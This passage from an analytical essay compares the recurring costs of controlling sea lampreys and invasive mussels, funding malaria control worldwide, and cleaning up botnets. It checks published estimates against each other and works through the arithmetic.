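Official sources value the Great Lakes fishery at either 5.1 billion or more than 7 billion dollars a year. Caroffino and Siefkes describe the 5.1 billion as economic activity, and Chocolay Township uses the same number for sport and commercial fishing together. The Commission used 7.5 billion in its request to Canada. Currency could account for much of the difference, because 5.1 billion US dollars is about 7 billion Canadian, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A Commission spokesman was already telling an American audience in 2015 that the fishery was worth 7 billion (Michigan Public, 2015), so the lower number probably comes from a newer estimate.

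Neither figure measures what lamprey control achieves. Economic activity includes what anglers spend on tackle, boats, fuel, food and lodging, and if the fishing collapsed they would spend much of that money on something else. Dividing 5.1 billion by 29 million therefore gives a return, about 176 to 1, that is far too high.

A better measure is the fish that lampreys would otherwise kill. The spokesman, Marc Gaden, said in 2015 that the annual kill had fallen from about 110 million pounds to less than 10 million, and he valued the benefit at about a billion dollars a year. That works out at ten dollars a pound. The 2024/25 request to Canada claims 12.4 million kilograms of fish protected, worth 372 million Canadian dollars, which is also about ten US dollars a pound. (The smaller quantity looks like Canada's 31 percent share of a total of 40 million kilograms.)

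On these figures the benefit is 34 times the lower estimate of the cost. Ten dollars a pound is a high price for every fish, including those that nobody would have caught. Some of the fish that lampreys kill would also have died of something else. And lampreys could not kill 110 million pounds every year for long, because they would run out of large fish, as they nearly did in the middle of the last century. But the case for control doesn't depend on the ten-dollar price, because even at one dollar a pound, 100 million pounds of fish would be worth more than twice the highest estimate of the cost.

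Barber and Van Kempen estimate that each lamprey that reaches adulthood kills up to 40 pounds of fish. At that rate, the 278,000 or so adults of 2026 would have killed up to 11 million pounds, worth about 110 million dollars at the same price per pound. Adding 29 million for management brings the recurring cost to roughly 140 million dollars a year, nearly four fifths of which is the value of fish that lampreys still kill.

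### What happens when control lapses

The pandemic interrupted lamprey control in 2020 and 2021. Travel restrictions stopped it completely in Lake Ontario and reduced it elsewhere. The missed larvae grew up and entered the lakes, and by 2024 lampreys were above target in all five Great Lakes, according to Outdoor News' *COVID-19 work stoppage gave rise to invasive sea lampreys in Great Lakes*. In Lake Ontario, the lamprey index averaged about 39,000 over 2023 and 2024, nearly three times the target. It fell to 11,584 in 2025, when numbers across the lakes appeared to be back at pre-pandemic levels, according to Outdoor News' *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels*.

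Caroffino and Siefkes estimate the economic loss at nearly $90 million in Lake Ontario and nearly $270 million across all the Great Lakes. Control normally costs about $26 million a year. Even if the governments had saved all of that for two years, the loss would have been five times the saving.

Siefkes works for the Commission, which has an interest in showing that lapses are expensive, and the article gives no method. The lamprey counts allow a partial check. Over 2023 and 2024 combined, Lake Ontario had about 112,000 more adult lampreys than its target allowed. If each killed 40 pounds of fish worth ten dollars a pound, the damage would be about $45 million. That is half the published loss, but it leaves out 2022, when the first of the missed larvae could have returned as adults. The published figure is therefore plausible, though it is hard to see why the article calls it conservative.

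Barber and Van Kempen compare each year's control work with the count of adult lampreys two years later, because that is when the effect first shows. A government that cuts the programme therefore saves money at once but sees no increase in adult lampreys for two years, by which time several more generations of larvae may be in the streams.

The Fish and Wildlife Service's lamprey programme faced a smaller test in 2025, when federal job cuts removed a dozen workers and a freeze stopped the hiring of seasonal staff. Outdoor News' *Staffing for sea lamprey control program is back on track* reported that the freeze was later lifted, and the season went ahead. Crews treated 93 streams, fewer than the 110 in the budget request, though Barber and Van Kempen describe the work as consistent with the long-term control plan. Any effect of the disruption would first appear in the adult lampreys of 2027,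 so the good results of 2026 don't show that it was harmless.

Canada's payments have been unreliable for longer. The fisheries department held the Commission's Canadian funding and did the lamprey work, so it could decide how much to pass on. In the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2025), Senator Colin Deacon said the department had withheld 70 to 75 million Canadian dollars over about 20 years. That is roughly 3.6 million a year, or a third of what the Commission now requests from Canada for lamprey control.

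*Parliamentary Secretary Vance Badawey highlights Great Lakes Fishery Commission investments* (Government of Canada, 2022) records that Canada's 2022 budget promised $44.9 million over five years, and $9 million a year after that, to meet the country's share. The fisheries department redirected part of the money the same year, and commissioners from one country refused to meet those from the other for the first time in the Commission's history. The foreign ministry has since taken over responsibility for the Commission, but the lamprey control money has stayed with the fisheries department. Gaden, now the Commission's executive secretary, told the senators that both countries were meeting their obligations for the first time in decades.

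A single budget thus makes it easy to see what suppression costs, but also makes the funding easy to cut. The programme would be even harder to sustain if lampricide stopped working, and Caroffino and Siefkes warn that lampreys could evolve resistance to it, as bacteria do to antibiotics. The Commission is preparing alternatives. CKNX News Today's *Great Lakes sea lamprey crackdown enters new 5-year phase* (2025) describes a programme running to 2029 that adds electrical barriers, traps, scents and the release of sterile males to the existing methods.

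### Mussels and their many separate bills

Zebra and quagga mussels, which reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s, attach to hard surfaces in dense layers and block intake pipes, screens and cooling systems. Nobody has a way to clear them from a large lake, so the operators of each water or power plant protect their own equipment. They scrape or flush the pipes, filter the water, dose it with chlorine or other chemicals, or coat surfaces so that mussels can't grip. Customers pay for this work through their water and electricity bills, where they can't tell it apart from other maintenance.

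Connelly, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made the best-known estimate of what zebra mussels cost drinking water and power plants in *Economic Impacts of Zebra Mussels on Drinking Water Treatment and Electric Power Generation Facilities*. They surveyed plants within the mussels' North American range about their spending, then scaled up the answers to cover plants that had not taken part. The total for 1989 to 2004 was $267 million, with an uncertainty range of $161 million to $467 million. That averages about $17 million a year, with a range of $10 million to $29 million.

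Only 36 percent of the surveyed plants had any costs from mussels. Among those that did, the average fell from $44,000 a year in the early years of infestation to $30,000 later. Much of the early expense probably went to working out what to do and refitting equipment, after which protection became routine. A forecast of later costs based on a plant's first few years with mussels would therefore be too high.

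The survey predates the 2007 discovery of quagga mussels in Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, so it leaves out the large dams and aqueducts of the lower Colorado River. It also excludes factories, irrigation systems, marinas and private boats, as well as the damage mussels do to native wildlife by filtering food out of the water.

A much larger figure, a billion dollars a year, appears in many news stories and government documents. It became popular through *Update on the environmental and economic costs associated with alien-invasive species in the United States* (Pimentel, Zuniga and Morrison, 2005), which took it from a 2002 US Army source. An earlier version of the tally, published in 2000, put the cost of zebra mussels at only 100 million dollars. The mussels spread in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold increase.

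The billion-dollar figure is about 60 times the survey's annual average and 34 times the top of its range. The survey covered only water and power plants, and a full count of mussel damage would certainly exceed what they pay. But Connelly and colleagues chose those plants because earlier research had found the greatest impacts there, so the remaining users would need to lose a great deal to make up the difference. The billion-dollar figure may be right for the whole country today, but its origin gives little reason to believe it.

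### Paying to keep mussels out

Mussels travel between lakes on boats and trailers, so western states stop boats at roadside stations to inspect and clean them. The federal contribution is small. Eastman lists 3.5 million dollars in 2026 for preventing the spread of zebra and quagga mussels, and the House bill would keep that amount in 2027. States pay for many of the inspections themselves, often partly through fees on boat owners, so the cost of prevention, like the cost of damage, is spread among many payers.

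Idaho has gone further and tried to wipe out a new infestation. In September 2023 the state found quagga mussel larvae in the Snake River near Twin Falls. It closed the affected stretch and treated the water with a copper compound that October, at a cost of about $3 million. The copper also killed several tons of fish. A year later larvae turned up in the same part of the river, and the state treated it again.

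Whether this is good value depends on what an established population would cost. A state task force estimated in 2009 that mussels could cost Idaho about $94 million a year, counting damage to dams, water supplies, irrigation and fishing. If that estimate is right, a $3 million treatment pays for itself when it has more than about a 3 percent chance of delaying establishment by a year.

The 94 million dollars is a projection and may be far too high. Connelly and colleagues found that mussels cost an affected plant 30,000 dollars a year, and at that rate it would take more than 3,000 plants to reach the projected total. Idaho depends heavily on irrigation and hydropower, so its costs could well be higher than those of an eastern state with the same number of water plants. If the true cost were only a tenth of the projection, the treatment would need about a one-in-three chance of delaying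 the mussels by a year to break even. It could still be worthwhile, especially since mussels that spread downstream would reach the dams of the Columbia River, but repeated treatments would be much harder to justify if larvae kept returning.

| Cost | Amount per year (US$) | Who pays | Result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamprey control and research | 29 to 46 million | Taxpayers in both countries | Numbers down about 90 percent in most areas | Good on budgets and counts; the lamprey share is inferred |
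| Fish still lost to lampreys | Up to about 110 million | Mostly anglers and fishing businesses | Continuing loss | Weak; depends on a price of ten dollars a pound |
| Mussels at water and power plants | About 17 million, average for 1989–2004 | Utilities and their customers | Plants keep running and mussels remain | Fair, but old |
| All mussel costs in the United States | 1 billion | Many separate users | Unclear | Poor |
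| Federal spending to stop mussels spreading | 3.5 million | US taxpayers | Unclear | Good on spending, little on effect |
| Idaho's river treatment | About 3 million per treatment | Mainly the state | Larvae found again a year later | Good on cost; the long-term effect is uncertain |

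## What does the world spend each year on malaria?

Governments and donors spent about 3.9 billion dollars on malaria in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *World malaria report 2025*. Malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes, still caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths that year. About 95 percent of the deaths were in WHO's African Region, where three quarters of the people who died were children under five. WHO had calculated that meeting its targets would take 9.3 billion dollars a year by 2025, and spending in 2024 was 42 percent of that.

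At this level of spending, the rate of malaria cases has stayed roughly steady. There were 59 cases per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 and 64 in 2024. WHO's targets required a rate of 18 in 2024.

The case numbers are themselves estimates, because many of the worst-affected countries don't record cases well enough for WHO to use their counts directly. For these countries, WHO uses a model that combines almost 60,000 survey records of infection with data on the environment, nets and drugs. The model estimates how many children carry the parasite in each five-kilometre square, then converts that into cases. The death estimates are slow to change because, for the African countries with the most deaths, WHO reused malaria's 2021 share of child deaths for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

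### What the 3.9 billion includes

The total covers 80 countries where malaria is endemic and ten that have recently got rid of it. It includes foreign aid for malaria, the spending that national malaria programmes report, and an estimate of what public clinics and hospitals spend on treating patients. Where a programme can't report its spending, WHO uses the programme's budget instead.

The treatment estimate multiplies patients by standard costs. WHO assumes that 1 to 3 percent of ordinary cases become severe, that hospitals admit 50 to 80 percent of severe cases, and that each admitted patient stays three days. At hypothetical costs of 3 dollars for a clinic visit and 10 dollars for a day in hospital, treating 1,000 patients would cost about 3,330 dollars if 2 percent became severely ill and hospitals admitted 65 percent of those. If the number of patients doubled, the estimate would double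 too, and the increase would appear in the total as extra spending by the country's government, so a rise in domestic malaria funding can reflect an increase in malaria cases.

The total leaves out what households pay for medicine, tests and private care, a serious omission because patients in many countries rely heavily on private sellers. It also leaves out missed schooling and wages lost to illness. General support for health systems counts only where a donor labels it as malaria spending. Research spending is separate and came to $736 million in 2024.

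The 3.9 billion dollars may not all have been spent in 2024. The total includes 813 million that the United States allocated to its own malaria programmes that year. WHO warns that this money may be paid out over several years, and doesn't yet know which countries received it. Without it, the total would be about 3.1 billion. For most other donor governments, WHO had to use 2023 figures.

### Who pays

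| Payer | Spending in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of endemic countries | 1.7 billion | 44 percent |
| United States | 1.4 billion | 36 percent |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada | nearly 0.4 billion | about 10 percent |
| Other donors | 0.32 billion | about 8 percent |

The table credits money to the government that first provided it, even if it passed through an international body. The largest such body is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools donations and makes grants to countries. It paid out $1.2 billion for malaria in 2024, the least since 2015, partly because many of its grants were near the end of their cycle.

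From 2010 to 2024, endemic countries paid about a third of the total. Their share was 44 percent in 2024, which WHO attributes partly to unusually large values from a few countries and partly to lower contributions from several donors. The higher share is therefore weak evidence of a move towards self-reliance. If the United States spent none of its $813 million that year, the endemic countries' share was about 55 percent, with no increase in their own spending.

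### How WHO set the target

The target comes from *Global investment targets for malaria control and elimination between 2016 and 2030* (Patouillard, Griffin and colleagues, 2017). The study used a model of how malaria spreads to project what would happen if 97 countries expanded all the measures that WHO recommended, and then estimated what those measures would cost public health services. The goal was to cut both cases and deaths per person at risk by at least 90 percent between 2015 and 2030, and to eliminate malaria from 35 countries.

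An earlier estimate put the required spending on malaria at 7.7 billion dollars a year by 2025, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 10.9 billion. In 2021, WHO raised the 2025 figure to 9.3 billion and put the 2030 figure at 10.3 billion. The required spending keeps rising even though cases are supposed to fall steeply, because nets and preventive drugs have to reach everyone at risk, including people who would never have caught malaria.

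The 42 percent figure is also slightly too high, because it compares a target in 2021 dollars with spending in 2024 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 16 percent between those years, so the target is about 10.8 billion in 2024 dollars. Actual spending met 36 percent of that, which leaves a gap of 6.9 billion dollars a year instead of 5.4 billion.

In the 2017 study, the full programme would cost 4.30 dollars per person at risk in 2025, while keeping coverage where it was would cost 2.30. The study's totals imply about 1.8 billion people at risk, so maintaining coverage would cost about 4.1 billion dollars a year. That is close to the 3.9 billion the world now spends, and cases per person have changed little since 2015. The match is partly luck, since prices have risen and the mix of nets and drugs has changed, but it suggests that keeping malaria at today's level costs roughly 3.9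 billion dollars a year.

If that cost stayed flat forever, its present value at a 3 percent discount rate would be 130 billion dollars. The 9.3 billion shouldn't be valued the same way, because it pays for a programme meant to reduce malaria. Some of the spending could stop if enough countries eliminated the disease.

### Why the bill comes back every year

Insecticide-treated nets, which protect sleepers and kill mosquitoes that land on them, tear and lose their insecticide. Countries therefore repeat their mass distributions about every three years. Planners count two people to a net. Suppose a net costs 3 dollars and delivering it costs another 1.50, both assumed prices. The annual cost per person is

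(3.00 + 1.50) ÷ (2 people × 3 years) = 0.75 dollars

Including interest at 3 percent, as the first section did for the barrier, adds about 5 cents to the net's yearly cost. If the net lasts only two years, it costs 1.13 dollars a year, or 50 percent more.

The real cost per protected person is probably higher. Manufacturers shipped roughly 630 million nets to sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024, enough for about 1.26 billion people at two to a net, or nearly everyone in the region. But WHO estimates that 54 percent of people had access to a net in 2024, and 47 percent slept under one. Some nets were still in transit or storage, some had probably worn out early, and some households had more than they needed. At the assumed prices, the shipments cost about 945 million dollars a year, or roughly 1.40 dollars for each person who had access to a net.

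The three-year cycle also makes single-year figures misleading. National programmes in sub-Saharan Africa gave out 81 million fewer nets in 2024 than in 2023, a fall of a third, mainly because fewer countries had a mass campaign due. Cases can rise sharply when a country doesn't replace its nets on time. In Madagascar, estimated cases have more than doubled since 2022, which WHO attributes to extreme weather that disrupted health care and to nets that expired before replacements arrived.

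Preventive drugs have to be given again even sooner. In 20 African countries, health workers give young children a course of medicine about once a month during the rainy season, when most transmission happens. In 2024 they reached an average of 54 million children per round and used about 228 million courses, or just over four per child. At an assumed 1 dollar per course including delivery, this costs about 4 dollars per child each year, several times the cost of protecting one person with a net. The same children need the drugs again the next year, and late deliveries are of little use because the rounds have to start before the season does.

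Each year's newborns also lack the partial immunity that people in malarial areas build up through repeated infection, and adults can lose it if they spend years away. Vaccines help, and 24 countries had introduced them by October 2025, but they require four doses. In the areas that tried the vaccine first, 63 to 75 percent of children received three doses and only 33 to 53 percent received the fourth. Even if every child received all four, the next year's babies would still need to be vaccinated.

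Insecticide resistance makes the same protection more expensive. WHO reports that mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids, the standard insecticide on nets, were found in 48 of the 53 countries that monitored for them between 2020 and 2024. Newer nets, which add a second chemical, made up 10 percent of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84 percent in 2024. Each extra dollar per net adds about 17 cents a year for every person covered, and would have added 185 million dollars to the cost of the nets shipped worldwide in 2024.

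The parasite is changing as well. Partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria treatments, has reached at least four African countries. Some parasites have also lost the gene for the protein that the most common rapid test detects, so countries where this is widespread have to switch to different tests. Malaria programmes are already paying for these changes, while sea lampreys' resistance to the poison used against them is still only a worry for the future.

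### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The 3.9 billion figure predates the largest cuts. Between 2024 and 2025, total health aid fell by 21 percent, and US health aid fell by 67 percent. The US government froze payments for projects already under way, cancelled most of its foreign aid awards and closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. It has since reinstated some of the awards. Britain plans to reduce its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income starting in 2027, and France and Germany have also signalled cuts.

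If American funding for malaria fell by the same 67 percent, the loss would be about 940 million dollars a year, or 24 percent of the 2024 total. The actual loss could be smaller or larger, because the 67 percent figure covers all health aid.

The Global Fund also has less to spend. Its *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes abrupt cuts in international financing during 2025 that put health programmes worldwide under enormous pressure. At its fundraising summit in November 2025, the Fund announced pledges of 11.34 billion dollars towards a target of 18 billion, to fund three years of grants for all three of its diseases. Some large donors had yet to announce their pledges, which is one reason published totals differ. The previous round raised about 15.7 billion. If malaria grants shrank in the same proportion from their 2024 level of 1.2 billion, countries would lose about 330 million dollars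 a year. Part of that overlaps with the American loss above, since the United States also gives to the Fund.

The effects of the funding cuts have been mixed so far. Most net and seasonal drug campaigns went ahead in 2025, often because the supplies had already arrived. But allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) describes increases in malaria across that region over the past two years. allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the country's cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths from two to 16. The cuts may not explain Botswana's outbreak, since *Southern Africa* names climate change as well as funding cuts among the threats.

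Elsewhere, malaria has fallen sharply. Burkina Faso reported 32 percent fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and deaths fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi's cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. In allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), the head of the country's malaria programme partly credited nets distributed in 2024 and 2025.

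Both countries were among the five that received the most nets from manufacturers in 2024, before the cuts. Those nets will need replacing around 2027 or 2028. Good results in 2025 and 2026 may therefore reflect nets delivered before the cuts, just as a good lamprey count can reflect work done two years earlier, so they are weak evidence that malaria programmes can manage on less money.

The cuts have also damaged the data needed to measure their effects. Of 21 national malaria programmes that answered a survey in 2025, 71 percent had cancelled or reduced checks on data quality. WHO's model depends on household health surveys. Of 36 such surveys active or planned for that year, 11 were on hold pending new funding and another seven had no way to continue.

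### What would a 30 percent cut do?

The African Leaders Malaria Alliance, a coalition of African heads of state, has published a forecast in which a 30 percent cut in malaria funding leads to 146 million more cases, 397,000 more deaths and 37 billion dollars of lost economic output by 2030. The alliance campaigns for more malaria funding, and its members' governments receive much of the aid, so it has an interest in a high estimate of the harm. The forecast also depends on the cut lasting and on nobody else replacing the money.

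The numbers fit together plausibly. Spread over the five years from 2026 to 2030, the extra illness adds 29 million cases and 79,000 deaths a year, or 10 percent and 13 percent of the 2024 totals. That is a modest increase for a loss of nearly a third of the money. The extra cases are slightly deadlier than today's, at 2.7 deaths per 1,000 instead of 2.2, which makes sense if a cut also leaves clinics short of drugs.

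A 30 percent cut to the 3.9 billion dollars spent each year would save donors and governments about 1.2 billion a year, or 5.9 billion over five years. On the alliance's figures, they would save about 15,000 dollars for each additional death. The same figures imply that African economies would lose more than six dollars of output for every dollar saved, and most of the people who lost that output would not be the taxpayers who saved the money.

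The economic part is the weakest, because forecasting lost output requires assumptions about how illness affects work, investment and trade as well as how malaria spreads. *Price Of Retreat*, from Malaria No More UK, another campaigning organisation, forecasts that Africa would lose 30 billion dollars of output by 2040 if the Global Fund raised 20 percent less. The Fund supplies about a third of malaria money, so this would cut total malaria funding by only about 6 percent. The alliance forecasts only slightly more lost output from a cut five times as large, although its forecast ends ten years earlier. The two forecasts aren't necessarily inconsistent, but neither can be scaled up or down to check the other.

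The alliance's forecast implies about 250 dollars of lost output per extra malaria case, including the cases that end in death. At that rate, the 282 million cases of 2024 would cost around 70 billion dollars, 18 times what the world spent on fighting the disease. The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and applying it to every existing case adds further uncertainty. But even if the true loss were a tenth as large, it would still exceed that spending. This estimate leaves out any value placed on the 610,000 lives lost beyond their economic output.

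WHO's estimate of what malaria control achieves is far more favourable than the alliance's. WHO estimates that a million deaths were averted in 2024, and dividing 3.9 billion dollars by a million gives 3,900 dollars per death. That figure is too low, because WHO assumes that malaria would otherwise have stayed as common and as deadly as it was in 2000, though it acknowledges that higher incomes and the growth of cities probably also helped to reduce it. The alliance's figure of 15,000 dollars is more useful to a donor, because it is based on the effect of cutting some of the funding for existing programmes.

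### Keeping malaria out after elimination

A country that eliminates malaria still has to keep looking for it, because travellers bring the parasite back and the mosquitoes that can spread it often remain. Malaria-free countries reported 23,945 cases in 2024, nearly all of them caught abroad. Algeria found 3,106 imported cases, and China found 2,781. Health workers have to find and treat such cases before local mosquitoes pick up the parasite and pass it on.

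WHO certified Cabo Verde as malaria-free in January 2024, after several years without local transmission. Nineteen people caught malaria there that year, and two of them died, while a dengue epidemic was straining the health system. Iran had no local cases from 2018 to 2021, then about 6,000 over the following three years. The worst of those years, 2023, had more than five times as many cases as 2013, before the country reached zero.

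Keeping malaria out should still cost much less than controlling a large epidemic. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, argues in *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) that countries that have eliminated the disease need to spend only a fraction of what they did before, though he doesn't say what fraction.

*Malaria elimination transmission and costing in the Asia-Pacific* models a scenario in which 22 countries all eliminate malaria by 2030. Their combined annual cost rises from $1.51 billion in 2017 to a peak of $4.29 billion in 2020, then falls below $450 million in 2030, with lower costs continuing after that. The 2030 cost is less than a third of the 2017 cost and about a tenth of the peak.

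Spending never reached the projected peak. WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions, which contain most of the 22 countries, received about 195 million dollars for malaria in 2024, though some money that WHO couldn't assign to a region may also have gone there. Even so, several countries made great progress. In the countries around the Mekong river, local cases of the deadliest kind of malaria fell by 89 percent between 2015 and 2024. The model probably overstated what such progress costs, at least in places with good health services and fairly little malaria to begin with, and it may also have overstated the cost of keeping malaria out.

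Temporary funding is a particular problem at this stage. The Global Fund used to support a WHO initiative that helped a group of countries reach zero cases and stay there, but the initiative has had no funding since 2024. Reported cases in the group rose by 52 percent that year, almost entirely because of an outbreak in the Comoros, so the loss of funding may have contributed little to the rise. But countries with no malaria struggle to compete for malaria grants, and their health ministries have more visible diseases to deal with.

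The 3.9 billion leaves out most of what malaria-free countries spend to keep the disease out. WHO counts 105 countries as malaria-free, but its total includes only ten of them, which eliminated malaria recently. In the others, the cost is part of the ordinary budgets of laboratories, hospitals and public health departments, much as the cost of clearing mussels from pipes is part of water bills.

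## What does it cost to keep cleaning up botnets, and who pays?

There is no reliable global total for the cost of cleaning up botnets, the networks of infected computers and devices that criminals control remotely. The known budgets are small. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infections worldwide, spends about 4.8 million dollars a year, and Germany's national clean-up centre cost about 2 million euros to set up and run for its first year. The owners of infected machines probably bear most of the cost. The best-known estimate of what they pay, 10 billion dollars a year, is a rough extrapolation from 2012.

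Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Unlike lampreys and mosquitoes, botnets have operators who change their methods in response to control efforts and can buy replacements for the machines they lose.

### From detection to a clean machine

Defenders find infected machines by their behaviour, such as sending spam to a trap address that nobody uses, or by intercepting the botnet's own communications. Traps catch machines from many botnets but sometimes flag uninfected machines, while interception produces very few false alarms but covers only one botnet at a time (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*).

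The usual way to intercept a botnet's traffic is *sinkholing*. An infected machine regularly looks up a domain name to find the server that sends it instructions. If defenders take over that name, the machine contacts their server instead, which records the machine's address and sends no instructions. The machine is still infected, so somebody has to keep the sinkhole running until the owner cleans the machine or throws it away.

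Sinkholing can take a lot of work. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the fight over Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Each day the infected machines tried 250 new domain names. The criminals needed to register only one of them to regain control, so the defenders had to register or block all 250. A later version raised the number to 50,000 a day, or about 18 million a year. At an assumed 10 dollars each, registering them all would have cost more than 180 million dollars a year. It helped the defenders that the registries, which manage domain names, had joined the effort.

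Shadowserver now does much of this work. It scans the internet many times a day, sinkholes hundreds of botnets and sends free daily reports to more than 10,000 organisations, according to Shadowserver (2026). Shadowserver's *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025) puts its operating costs at 400,000 dollars a month, which is about 530 dollars a year for each of the 9,000 organisations it then served. Fewer than 1 percent of them contributed any money. Its other income comes from grants, donations, funded projects and fees from partner organisations. These partners can influence what Shadowserver scans for and sinkholes.

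Shadowserver also says it helps police forces and national response teams notify millions of victims a day. Even at one million a day, its whole budget comes to just over a cent per notification.

The later steps cost far more per machine. A report to a network identifies an infected connection only by its internet address, and usually only the internet provider knows which customer is using it. *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* (Clayton, 2010) collected estimates of 20 to 50 dollars for a single support call and found that a provider's yearly profit per customer was about 60 to 67 dollars, so one call could use up most of that profit.

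| Step | Who usually pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines, sinkholing, reporting | Donors, partner organisations, police | 4.8 million dollars a year for Shadowserver's worldwide service |
| Telling the owner | Internet provider | 20 to 50 dollars if it takes a support call, much less if automated |
| Cleaning by a technician | Owner | About 52 dollars in Luxembourg and 90 in the United States in 2010 |
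| Replacing the machine | Owner | The price of a new one |

Security updates and antivirus software remove many infections automatically, without a technician, but they sometimes fail. In a 2006 American survey that Clayton cites, 34 percent of households with a virus problem wiped their hard drives, and 8 percent bought a new computer.

### Why machines stay infected

The owner of an infected computer may not notice anything wrong. If the malicious software sends spam or attacks other people's websites without stealing from the owner, removing it takes the owner's time and money and mainly benefits strangers. Suppose cleaning an infected machine costs $70 and prevents $100 of damage a year to others and $5 to its owner. Cleaning it is worthwhile for society, but leaves the owner $65 worse off in the first year.

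An internet provider that warns its customers about infections pays for the calls and may annoy people, while most of the benefit goes to users of other networks. Spam filters put pressure on careless providers by blocking their customers' email, but Clayton considers this pressure slow and weak, especially on large providers that nobody can realistically block.

One solution is for all the providers in a country to act together, so that none gains by doing less. Australian, Dutch and German providers had made such agreements by 2010. Clayton proposed going further by paying for the cleanup with public money, as governments do for some public health measures.

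### Could a subsidy cost less than a dollar per person?

In Clayton's scheme, the internet provider would tell customers about an infection and point them to free removal tools. Anyone who couldn't fix the problem could call a technician for a small fee, and the government would pay the rest of the cost. Companies would compete for the contract by offering the lowest price per clean-up.

If a clean-up costs 70 dollars and the owner pays 30, the government would seem to owe 40. But the winning company also meets a steady stream of people with computer trouble, to whom it can sell antivirus software or a new machine. It should therefore be willing to bid as little as

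(1 − n) × (C − e − v × V) − n × N − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Clayton's value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of a clean-up | 70 dollars |
| e | Fee the owner pays | 30 dollars |
| n | Share of owners who buy a new computer instead | 5 percent |
| N | Profit on a new computer | 100 dollars |
| v | Share of the others who buy antivirus software | 50 percent |
| V | Profit on antivirus software | 42 dollars |
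| F | Expected profit from later sales, per customer | 4 dollars |

With these values the lowest bid is 0.95 × (70 − 30 − 21) − 5 − 4 = 9.05 dollars. Clayton's published answer is 11.05, which is correct if later sales bring in 2 dollars instead of 4. He then assumes that 1 percent of computers need cleaning each month and that half of their owners use the scheme. The government therefore pays for six clean-ups a year per 100 computers, which at 11.05 dollars each comes to 66 cents per computer. Since a rich country has about as many computers as people, the cost per person is similar. Clayton points out that adding fluoride to drinking water costs more, at 92 cents.

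The low price depends heavily on selling antivirus software. If nobody bought any, the bid would rise to about 30 dollars and the yearly cost to about 1.80 dollars per computer. Without any side sales, the government would pay 40 dollars, or 2.40 dollars per computer per year. To keep the yearly cost under a dollar per computer, the company has to sell antivirus software to roughly a third of the people it visits. That may have been realistic in 2010, but some companies already gave such software away to home users, and Microsoft was building protection into Windows.

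Clayton's infection rate may be too high. Clayton's assumption implies 12 infections a year per 100 computers, but *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton et al., 2012), which Clayton also worked on, reports that about 6 percent of British broadband customers had a machine in a botnet at some point in 2010. Halving the assumed rate would lower the scheme's cost to 33 cents.

Clayton left the costs of set-up, publicity, monitoring and audits out of the calculation, and assumed that internet providers could automate almost all of their part. If each of those 12 infections led to a 50-dollar support call, the providers would pay 6 dollars per computer per year, nine times the subsidy.

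So a bill of less than a dollar per taxpayer was plausible, but only because other people would pay most of the cost. At 70 dollars per clean-up, the full cost is 4.20 dollars per computer per year. Owners would pay 1.80 dollars of that in fees, and many would also buy software at around 70 dollars a copy. The model is evidence that a subsidy is affordable, but it can't establish whether the subsidy is worth paying because it doesn't estimate how long a cleaned computer stays clean or how much crime the scheme would prevent.

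### What national clean-up centres achieved

Germany tried a cheaper version called Botfrei, which the country's internet industry association launched in 2010 with some government funding. It told people about infections through their internet providers and offered free removal tools, a website and a call centre, but did not send technicians. In its first year it notified 315,518 people at a cost of about 2 million euros, including set-up, or 6.30 euros per person. Most of them ran an automatic tool, and fewer than 1 percent needed help by phone, so Clayton was probably right that most of the work could be automated.

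The cost of reaching everyone is less certain. Anderson and colleagues thought that Botfrei had notified about a quarter of the infected population and that full coverage would cost well under 10 million euros a year. Van Eeten, who also worked on that study, later gave a much bleaker estimate with other colleagues, citing Microsoft data suggesting that about 1 percent of Windows computers were infected at any moment. That was roughly a hundred times the number of notifications that the German and Spanish centres had sent. Growing Botfrei a hundredfold at the same unit cost would have cost 200 million euros, or about 2.50 euros per German. The unit cost would surely have fallen with scale, but perhaps not by enough to keep the total under 10 million.

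The Conficker botnet let researchers check whether such centres reduced infections. By 2009 defenders had cut most of it off from its creators, who later abandoned it, so changes in its size mostly reflected how quickly people cleaned or replaced their machines. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries.

The machines were hard to count because the sinkhole recorded internet addresses, and many providers change their customers' addresses. A German connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. The researchers therefore counted addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but still shows how fast the total is falling. They also removed periods when the sinkhole appeared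 to have failed, and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

In most countries infections grew, levelled off around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a nearly constant percentage. The researchers described the decline as

infected machines = H × e^(−γt)

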